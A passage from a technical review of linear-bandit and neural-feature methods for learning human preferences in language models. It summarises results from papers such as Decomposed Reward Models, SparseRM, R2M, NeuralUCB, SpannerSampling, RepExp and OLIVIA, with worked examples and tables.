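Here A is how much the error varies between one person's comparisons, and B is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. Suppose A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and the budget is 10,000 comparisons. With 100 raters making 100 comparisons each, the formula gives 0.010. With 10,000 raters making one each, it gives 0.002. Using many raters with one comparison each suits the evaluation of a fixed model, but fitting each rater's own weights requires several comparisons per rater.

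*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not use records of who made each comparison. Its Decomposed Reward Models start from a frozen reward model and about 550,000 comparisons. For each pair, the method subtracts the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the preferred one. It then finds the principal components of these differences, which are the perpendicular directions in which the differences vary most, and treats each of the top 100 as a separate reward. For a new "user", each reward's weight is proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly that reward predicts a few example choices.

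The users here were benchmark categories. Five categories, including humor, scientific rigor and storytelling, supplied five examples each, and the RewardBench categories supplied 15 each. The table compares the method with a single trained head and with random directions, using the better of two ways of drawing them:

| Frozen reward model and test | Single head | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
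|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, five categories | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, five categories | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

For Gemma-2B, random directions achieved about 70% of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from reweighting rather than from the particular components. The components depend on the preference labels only through an initial centering step, because swapping the preferred and rejected replies turns a difference z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. They therefore capture how replies differ, but not which ones people like. The information about preferences comes from the frozen network and the new user's examples.

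These results seem to conflict with the failure of the refitted last layer in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the training data differed. Training on varied real comparisons can encourage a reward model to represent humor and rigor, but training on the pooled choices of simulated users with conflicting tastes may do little to make it represent adverbs. When Luo and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter language model that was not a reward model, their method reached 79.6% on the five categories, well below the 90.0% for the much smaller Gemma-2B reward model. On RewardBench it did slightly better, at 83.0%.

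### What low-dimensional preferences would save

With Gemma-2B, accuracy stopped improving at about 100 of 2,048 components, and Barreto and colleagues used only 32 learned features. If 32 features were enough to describe any person's preferences, a bandit could learn a new person's weights much faster:

| | 2,048 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments before the d√T bound is informative | 4.2 million | 1,000 |
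| The same for √(dT log K), with 16 candidates | 5,700 | 90 |
| Factor √d that multiplies ε | 45 | 5.7 |

These figures again ignore constants and logarithms of T. They are for one person, and a regular user could realistically provide 90 judgments but not millions, so a bound that needs millions is useless here. The 32-feature model could also have an ε eight times as large without losing more to misspecification. But the figures leave out the comparisons used to train the features, and ε may rise if the discarded directions mattered to some people.

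In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when hidden states are reduced to fewer dimensions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They chose 128 directions that were active more often in preferred replies and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They then projected the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model rather than a reward model, onto these 256 directions and trained a small nonlinear head on the result.

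| Input to the head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| 256 random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Accuracy dropped with fewer than 256 directions and did not improve with more. Random directions lost only about two or three points, so the information is evidently spread widely across the hidden state, and a few hundred projections of almost any kind capture most of it. This supports a lower d, but the result comes from datasets with clear right answers, where the full hidden state already gave over 90% accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the subtler differences behind everyday preferences.

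Liu and colleagues also used the heads to filter a model's own outputs before training on them. Filtering with the chosen directions produced final models that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than filtering with the full hidden state. They suggest this is because the full hidden state changes more between the original data and the model's own text. The differences are no larger than the sampling error of a test with 1,000 examples, so this explanation is tentative.

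### Refitting the weights as outputs change

Reinforcement learning changes what a language model writes, so the reward model soon has to score outputs unlike those it was trained on. Its head may then need refitting, but that alone is not evidence that the true θ changes, since a linear bandit keeps refitting its estimate θ̂ even though θ is fixed.

If the reward is misspecified, though, the best-fitting weights depend on the outputs. Suppose raters prefer answers of about 200 words, and length is the only feature. While the model writes 50 to 150 words, the best weight on length is positive. If training lengthens its answers to 250 to 350 words, the best weight becomes negative, even though the raters' tastes have not changed.

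*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* by Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tests two ways of adapting a reward model during training. Both keep the language model inside the reward model frozen. One updates only the reward head. The other, called R2M, also adds a small attention module that reads the hidden states of the model in training, and updates the module and the head together. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against reference answers, according to an AI judge:

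| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Llama-3 8B | Summarization, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the head alone gained 0.8 to 2.6 points across four dialogue settings but lost more than eight in summarization. Further offline training of the whole reward model caused a similar loss, so the loss is not specific to updating the head.

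Neither method used new human judgments. In each round, the reward model scored a group of replies to the same prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies became the "preferred" and "rejected" examples for the next update. Because these labels come from the model's own scores, they can reinforce its errors but cannot reveal them. For example, a model with weights θ̂ = (0.9, 0.2) scores the earlier output A = (1, 0) above C = (0, 1), so it trains on A as the preferred output. A gradient step of size 0.3 then changes the weights to about (1.0, 0.1), even if every human rater would have chosen C.

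The larger gains from R2M suggest that the frozen last layer lacked useful information that new weights alone could not supply. But R2M also departs from the bandit model because its reward depends on the current state of the model in training. The same reply to the same prompt can therefore get a different score later, whereas a bandit's expected reward depends only on the prompt and the reply. Huang and colleagues did not test the linear bandit procedure, which keeps the embedding fixed and refits the weights to new human judgments of the model's latest replies.

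## Running linear bandits on neural features, 2018 to 2026

The guarantees for linear bandits assume fixed features, but a neural network learns by changing its features. Since 2018, researchers have combined linear bandits with neural networks in several ways, which often work well in tests. Most of those tests used rewards that a computer could check, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from human judgments.

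### Neural-linear bandits

A neural-linear bandit runs a linear bandit on an embedding φ taken from a network's last hidden layer. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared this design with dozens of alternatives. In the paper's version, the network trains every 20 rounds to predict rewards. The learner fits a separate linear model for each action to the 100 features of the last hidden layer, rather than using the network's output layer. It updates these models after every reward and chooses actions by Thompson sampling.

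They turned eight data sets into bandit problems. The table gives regret on five of them, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random:

| Method, with default settings | Mushrooms | Space shuttle | Forest cover | Stocks | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Thompson sampling on raw features | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Neural-linear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Network that always takes the best-looking action | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |

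Learned features helped a great deal on the shuttle data, but the plain linear method did better on the stock and joke data. The linear method's average rank across all the problems was 13.9 out of about 50, compared with 22 for the neural-linear method. The neural-linear method loses reward while its network is learning useful features.

Only the joke data contain human judgments of the options. The context is a person's ratings of 32 jokes, the actions are eight other jokes, and the reward is that person's rating of the joke the learner picks. A linear bandit did best on this data, the only test of human taste, but its features were ratings, so the result is little evidence about text embeddings. Its regret was also more than 60% of the regret from random choice, partly because regret is measured against the joke each person rated highest, which no learner could always predict.

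The neural-linear method did best where exploration mattered most. In the wheel, an artificial problem, each context is a point in a disc. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2 and four others usually give 1.0, but near the rim one of those four gives 50. A learner that settles on the safe action too early never finds the large rewards. Riquelme and colleagues report that the neural-linear method had almost ten times less regret on this problem than networks that chose greedily.

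### When the features move

Each time the network trains, the embedding of every past action changes, so the matrix V no longer matches the features. In the earlier worked case, the learner had seen an output with embedding (1, 0) four times, so V had diagonal entries 5 and 1 and the estimated weights were (0.4, 0). Suppose retraining swaps the two coordinates, so that the same output now has embedding (0, 1). With the old V and weights, the learner predicts a reward of 0 for it with an uncertainty of 1.00, as if nobody had ever rated it. An unrated output that has moved to (1, 0) gets a predicted reward of 0.4 and a low uncertainty.

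Riquelme and colleagues avoid this by storing all past data and recomputing every embedding each time they train the network. The number of passes through the network grows with the square of the number of rounds. With training every 20 rounds, a million rounds would take about 25 billion passes, which is feasible for a small network but not for a large language model.

Keeping only recent data uses less memory, but the learner loses information from its earlier exploration. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) showed this on the shuttle data with a memory of 100 examples per action. Regret jumped after every retraining because the learner restarted its exploration of bad actions.

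Their remedy, likelihood matching, carries the old uncertainty over to the new features. For each stored example, the new matrix M has to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

φ_newᵀM⁻¹φ_new = φ_oldᵀV⁻¹φ_old

In the example with swapped coordinates, a diagonal M needs a second entry of 5 to restore the output's low uncertainty. The network's retrained output layer supplies the starting estimate of the weights.

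This largely removed the jumps in regret on the shuttle data and raised total reward on eight of ten data sets, compared with limited memory alone. On the joke ratings, though, it lowered the total from 11,114 to 9,624, while a linear bandit on the raw features earned 14,080. This was possibly because the 100 stored examples per action do not determine M, a symmetric matrix with 1,275 free entries for 50 features. Finding M for 50 features already took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop, and for 2,048 features it would have about 2.1 million free entries. In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) developed a fully online version that performed about as well as unlimited memory.

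Zahavy and Mannor also tested the method on predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews of mobile phones. The learner earned 3,144 points with limited memory and 3,156 with full memory. People gave these ratings, but they were rating the phones, not the learner's predictions.

The argument for likelihood matching assumes that the reward is exactly linear in the features both before and after each retraining. Zahavy and Mannor concede that a learner that already had such features would not need a network to learn new ones. Freezing the network makes likelihood matching unnecessary, but it also prevents ratings from improving the features.

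### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, proved a regret bound for a bandit whose network keeps training. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, predicts rewards with the full network and uses the network's gradient as the embedding in the elliptical bonus. The gradient measures how much the predicted reward changes with a small change in each parameter. For a linear model θ·φ, the gradient is φ, so the bonus is the same as LinUCB's. For a very wide network, training changes each parameter so little that the prediction stays nearly linear in the gradient.

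The theorem assumes almost nothing about the reward except that it lies between 0 and 1. The network is so large that some setting of its parameters fits the reward of every output the learner will encounter, which makes the misspecification level ε effectively zero. The regret is of order d̃√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension:

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

Here H is a matrix with one row for each of the TK outputs available over T rounds. Its entries measure how similarly a very wide network treats two outputs. If the network treats most outputs as variations on a few patterns, d̃ is small. The bound also has a second term that grows when the reward varies in directions where H is small, so the bound is small only if the reward follows those patterns too.

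These conditions are hard to meet for text. One step of the proof requires a layer width of at least order T⁴K⁴, which is more than 10²⁸ units for a million rounds with 16 candidates. The width must also grow as outputs become more similar, and the theorem excludes identical outputs. The bonus is also hard to compute because its matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For a small head with 600,000 parameters, the matrix would have 360 billion entries.

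Effective dimension can also be so large that the bound is useless. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves that for some rewards, NeuralUCB's bound is at least T√(K/2). With K = 16 candidates that is 2.8T, although regret can never exceed T. This happens when the reward depends appreciably on every direction of H, including those in which the outputs hardly vary. The algorithm's actual regret may be much lower than the bound. Adding features to make the reward exactly linear can therefore loosen the regret bound here too, as it did for the embedding that gave every output its own coordinate.

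*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs less computation and has a bound of order √T under similar assumptions, including a very wide network. The network learns the features, but the bonus uses only the last hidden layer, as in a neural-linear bandit. With 100 units in that layer, the matrix has 10,000 entries, regardless of how many parameters the rest of the network has.

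### Choosing among embeddings

A developer who freezes the network still has to choose an embedding, and the choice can affect accuracy. Taking the embedding from six layers lower in a model changed the accuracy of one linear head by 5.8 points. Matteo Papini and colleagues studied this choice in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), assuming that the reward is exactly linear in every candidate embedding.

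With some embeddings, a learner can explore enough just by choosing the best output for each prompt. Suppose two prompts alternate, and their best outputs have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A learner that always gives the best output then collects data in both directions. If both best outputs have the embedding (1, 0), it can learn the reward's weight on the second coordinate only by sometimes giving worse outputs. Papini and colleagues show that total regret eventually stops growing when the best actions' embeddings span the embedding space and the best action's expected reward always exceeds the others' by at least a fixed margin.

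Their algorithm computes an upper confidence bound for each action under every embedding and keeps the lowest, which is the tightest because every bound is valid. It then takes the action whose retained bound is highest. Its regret is at most about log M times that of LinUCB with the best of the M embeddings. If the embeddings come from ten layers of a language model, one per layer, that factor is about 2.3.

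The method depends on exact linearity. If one embedding doesn't capture a distinction that raters care about, its bound for an excellent answer may be too low. Because the method takes the lowest bound, it would then use that one over the bounds from better embeddings.

### Sampling instead of searching

LinUCB takes the action with the highest score, which is impossible to find among 10^470 outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze a learner that can only draw samples from a language model and see their embeddings. They consider policies of the form

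π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(η θ·φ(x, y))

where π_ref is the reference model and φ is a frozen embedding. If the reward is exactly linear in φ, the best policy under the KL-regularized goal has this form.

The central quantity is coverage, C, the largest ratio of an output's probability under the best regularized policy to its probability under the reference model, over all prompts and outputs. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the reference model earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and η = 10. The best policy gives a good answer about 96% of the time, so C is about 960. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most e^η, the same bound that makes greedy sampling work.

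Because of this limit, the learner can sample instead of searching over all outputs. It can imitate the best policy by rejection sampling, drawing answers from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to e^(η·reward). This takes about C draws per accepted answer.

The algorithm, SpannerSampling, has two phases. In the first, it draws many pairs of answers to each prompt and collects ratings only when the uncertainty about the difference in reward, √(zᵀV⁻¹z), exceeds a threshold. Each rated pair multiplies det V by at least a fixed factor, so by the argument behind the elliptic potential lemma, the number of ratings stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws. A developer can therefore use more computation to find informative pairs without paying for more ratings.

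In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits θ to the rated differences, samples answers from the resulting policy and gets them rated. The policy treats a predicted difference as zero if it is still too uncertain. Otherwise, a few large overestimates could make the policy favor answers that the reference model almost never produces, and rejection sampling would take far more than C draws.

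With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of ratings needed to come within α of the best regularized value is of order

ηd²/α

when α is at most 1/η, ignoring logarithms. C does not appear. By contrast, online DPO, a common method that trains on ratings of the current model's own samples, can need on the order of C ratings. Greedy sampling had a similar factor of e^η in its bound, and SpannerSampling moves that factor from human labor to computation. For η = 10 and α = 0.01, the formula gives about 4.2 billion ratings with 2,048 features and a million with 32.

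The computation required unavoidably depends on C. Foster and colleagues prove that, when d is at least η³, an algorithm must either obtain ratings for a constant fraction of all possible outputs or draw on the order of min(C, e^(η/2)) samples. The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer that the reference model rarely writes. The learner can wait for that answer to appear or search for weights that make it likely, but the search takes exponentially many attempts when d is large.

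SpannerSampling stays within a polynomial of this limit, but the polynomial is large. Its sample bound is of order Cη² times the square of the number of ratings. With C = 960 and a million ratings, that is about 10^17 samples. The theorem shows that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of features, but the bound is too large to be practical.

Coverage can also be much worse for long texts. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, C is 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computation depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which here is 2. This algorithm requires the best policy to have the exponential form above at every token, which a linear reward for the whole text does not guarantee.

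### The elliptical bonus without a reward model

Three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 apply linear-bandit methods to language models or text embeddings. None collected human judgments of the learner's choices.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use only the part of a linear bandit that measures uncertainty. Their method, RepExp, selects a varied set of answers to one prompt:

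1. Sample a large pool of answers from the language model.
2. Average the last layer's hidden states over each answer's tokens and reduce the result to 512 numbers by a random projection. This is φ.
3. Pick one answer at random and set V = λI + φφᵀ.
4. Pick the answer with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ, add its φφᵀ to V, and repeat until k answers have been picked.

Suppose λ = 1 and RepExp first picks A from the earlier outputs A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). The bonus is then 0.68 for B and 1 for C, so it picks C next. RepExp uses the geometry of linear bandits but never estimates θ, and no reward affects the selection, so its success is not evidence that rewards are linear in hidden states. It requires that answers with different hidden states tend to differ in ways that affect whether they are correct.

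The main tests used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and measured how many answers the checker had to examine before it found a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved this number by over 50% compared with random selection on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, Python programming and the number puzzle Game of 24. Averaging the tokens' hidden states was more than twice as efficient as using only the hidden state of the last or next-to-last token.

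Strong models almost always benefited from RepExp, while a model with 0.5 billion parameters gained nothing or did worse. RepExp also failed to help when the researchers sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states but are no more likely to be right. For the same reason, a large bonus alone would poorly predict which answers people like.

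RepExp reduces the number of candidates that need checking but not the computation, since the pool has to be much larger than the selection. It is therefore most useful where checking is expensive. In a protein design test, it cut the average number of sequences to check before finding a plausible one from 240 to 6.7. A sequence counted as plausible if it got a high score from a structure-prediction model, which stood in for laboratory work. Tuyls and colleagues also suggest using RepExp to choose what experts annotate, since human judgment is expensive too, but they did not test this.

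They also added the bonus to the reward during reinforcement learning. Their baseline, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This tends to make the model repeat what already works. The trained model does better than the original with one attempt per problem, but can solve fewer problems with hundreds of attempts. RepExp prevented this loss by rewarding an answer for differing from the others in its group. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RepExp solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256.

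The hidden states change during this training, but the matrix doesn't become outdated because Tuyls and colleagues build a new one for every batch. As a result, the learner keeps no record of what it explored in earlier batches. A bandit that learns from human ratings would need that record to avoid collecting the same information twice.

### LinUCB against bandits that query a language model

A developer can describe past choices and rewards in a prompt and ask a language model what to do next, instead of fitting a linear model to an embedding. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. It also tests a mixture, in which the language model predicts each option's reward several times and the learner adds the spread of the predictions to their average as an exploration bonus.

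The first tests used an artificial movie-recommendation task with six kinds of reward. The table gives total regret, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | LinUCB | Language model chooses | Model predicts options separately | Model predicts options together | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in numerical features | 37 | 190 | 54 | 66 | 256 |
| Quadratic or cubic | 352 | 303 | 379 | 374 | 568 |
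| Piecewise linear | 182 | 347 | 150 | 150 | 297 |
| Sines and exponentials | 23 | 44 | 23 | 104 | 298 |
| Computed from features of the text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| Score from a language-model judge | 43 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 130 |

As expected, LinUCB had the lowest regret on the linear reward, but it also had the lowest regret on the reward with sines and exponentials, so a nonlinear reward does not by itself rule out a linear bandit. LinUCB lost most clearly on the reward computed from the text. On scores from the language-model judge, the closest of the six rewards to a human judgment, it trailed by about as much as results varied between runs.

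The second set of tests used real text. The learner assigned a bank customer's complaint or a factual question to one of 6, 50 or 77 categories, and its only feedback was whether the category was correct. This feedback came from labels people had assigned in advance, so nobody judged the learner's answers. LinUCB on text embeddings often matched or beat bandits that queried language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a small fraction of the cost.

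Berdica and colleagues then varied the size of the embedding from 2 to 768 numbers. With 2 to 16 numbers, LinUCB learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy, while with more it learned more slowly but reached a higher accuracy. This fits the tradeoff in the earlier bound d/√T + ε√d and suggests that the larger embeddings reduced ε enough to outweigh the increase in √d, at least for classifying texts. Some of the embeddings tested were Matryoshka embeddings, which a developer can cut to any length because training makes the first few coordinates useful on their own. Ordinary embeddings did better at medium sizes and about equally well at full size.

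From these results, Berdica and colleagues derive a two-step test for developers. The developer first asks whether the reward depends on an understanding of the text that goes beyond similarity between embeddings, and uses a language model if it does. If the answer is unclear, the developer runs LinUCB with embeddings of several sizes. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the language model's at a small or medium size, the language model is not worth its cost.

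The second step takes little work for classification because the correct category determines the reward for every possible choice, so a developer can rerun the data with each embedding. But human ratings of free text cover only the outputs that raters saw. LinUCB would choose different outputs with each embedding, so each run would need new ratings.

### An agent's choice of tools

*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies LinUCB to a language-model agent that alternates between reasoning in text and calling a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Before each call, the agent chooses from a list of tools short enough to score every option, so there is no search problem.

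A language model already makes this choice with a linear formula. Its output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a weight vector for each possible next token and favors the tokens with the highest scores. OLIVIA replaces those fixed weights with weights that LinUCB learns separately for each tool, and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Each tool's weights start at the average of the model's input embeddings for the words in its name, so they contain some information about what the tool does before learning begins.

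The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's calls that were correct with the share of the correct calls it made. ReAct is the same kind of agent but does not learn, and CLIN learns by writing notes to itself after each task.

| Model and method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ReAct | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-4B, CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
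| Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ReAct | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| Mistral-7B, CLIN | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, OLIVIA | 0.420 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA scored highest in seven of the eight comparisons. Its average lead over CLIN was 0.03. CLIN is a fairer baseline than ReAct, which gets no feedback.

The worst-case theory cannot explain this success. Mistral-7B's hidden state has d = 4,096 dimensions, so the d√T bound becomes informative only after about 17 million choices, far more than these benchmarks contain. The initial weights probably help, and similar tasks may produce hidden states that vary in relatively few directions. The bandit model also leaves out how each tool call changes what the agent reads next. LinUCB considers only the immediate reward, not whether a tool makes a later step easier.

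The reward was 1 if the chosen tool was still on a reference list of correct calls for the task, and 0 otherwise. An agent in real use has no such list, so it would need feedback from users or from an automatic check. People would find it easier to judge the finished task than every tool call, but in Yu and colleagues' simulations with a linear reward, the learner chose the best action 98% of the time with feedback at each step and 36% of the time with a reward only at the end.
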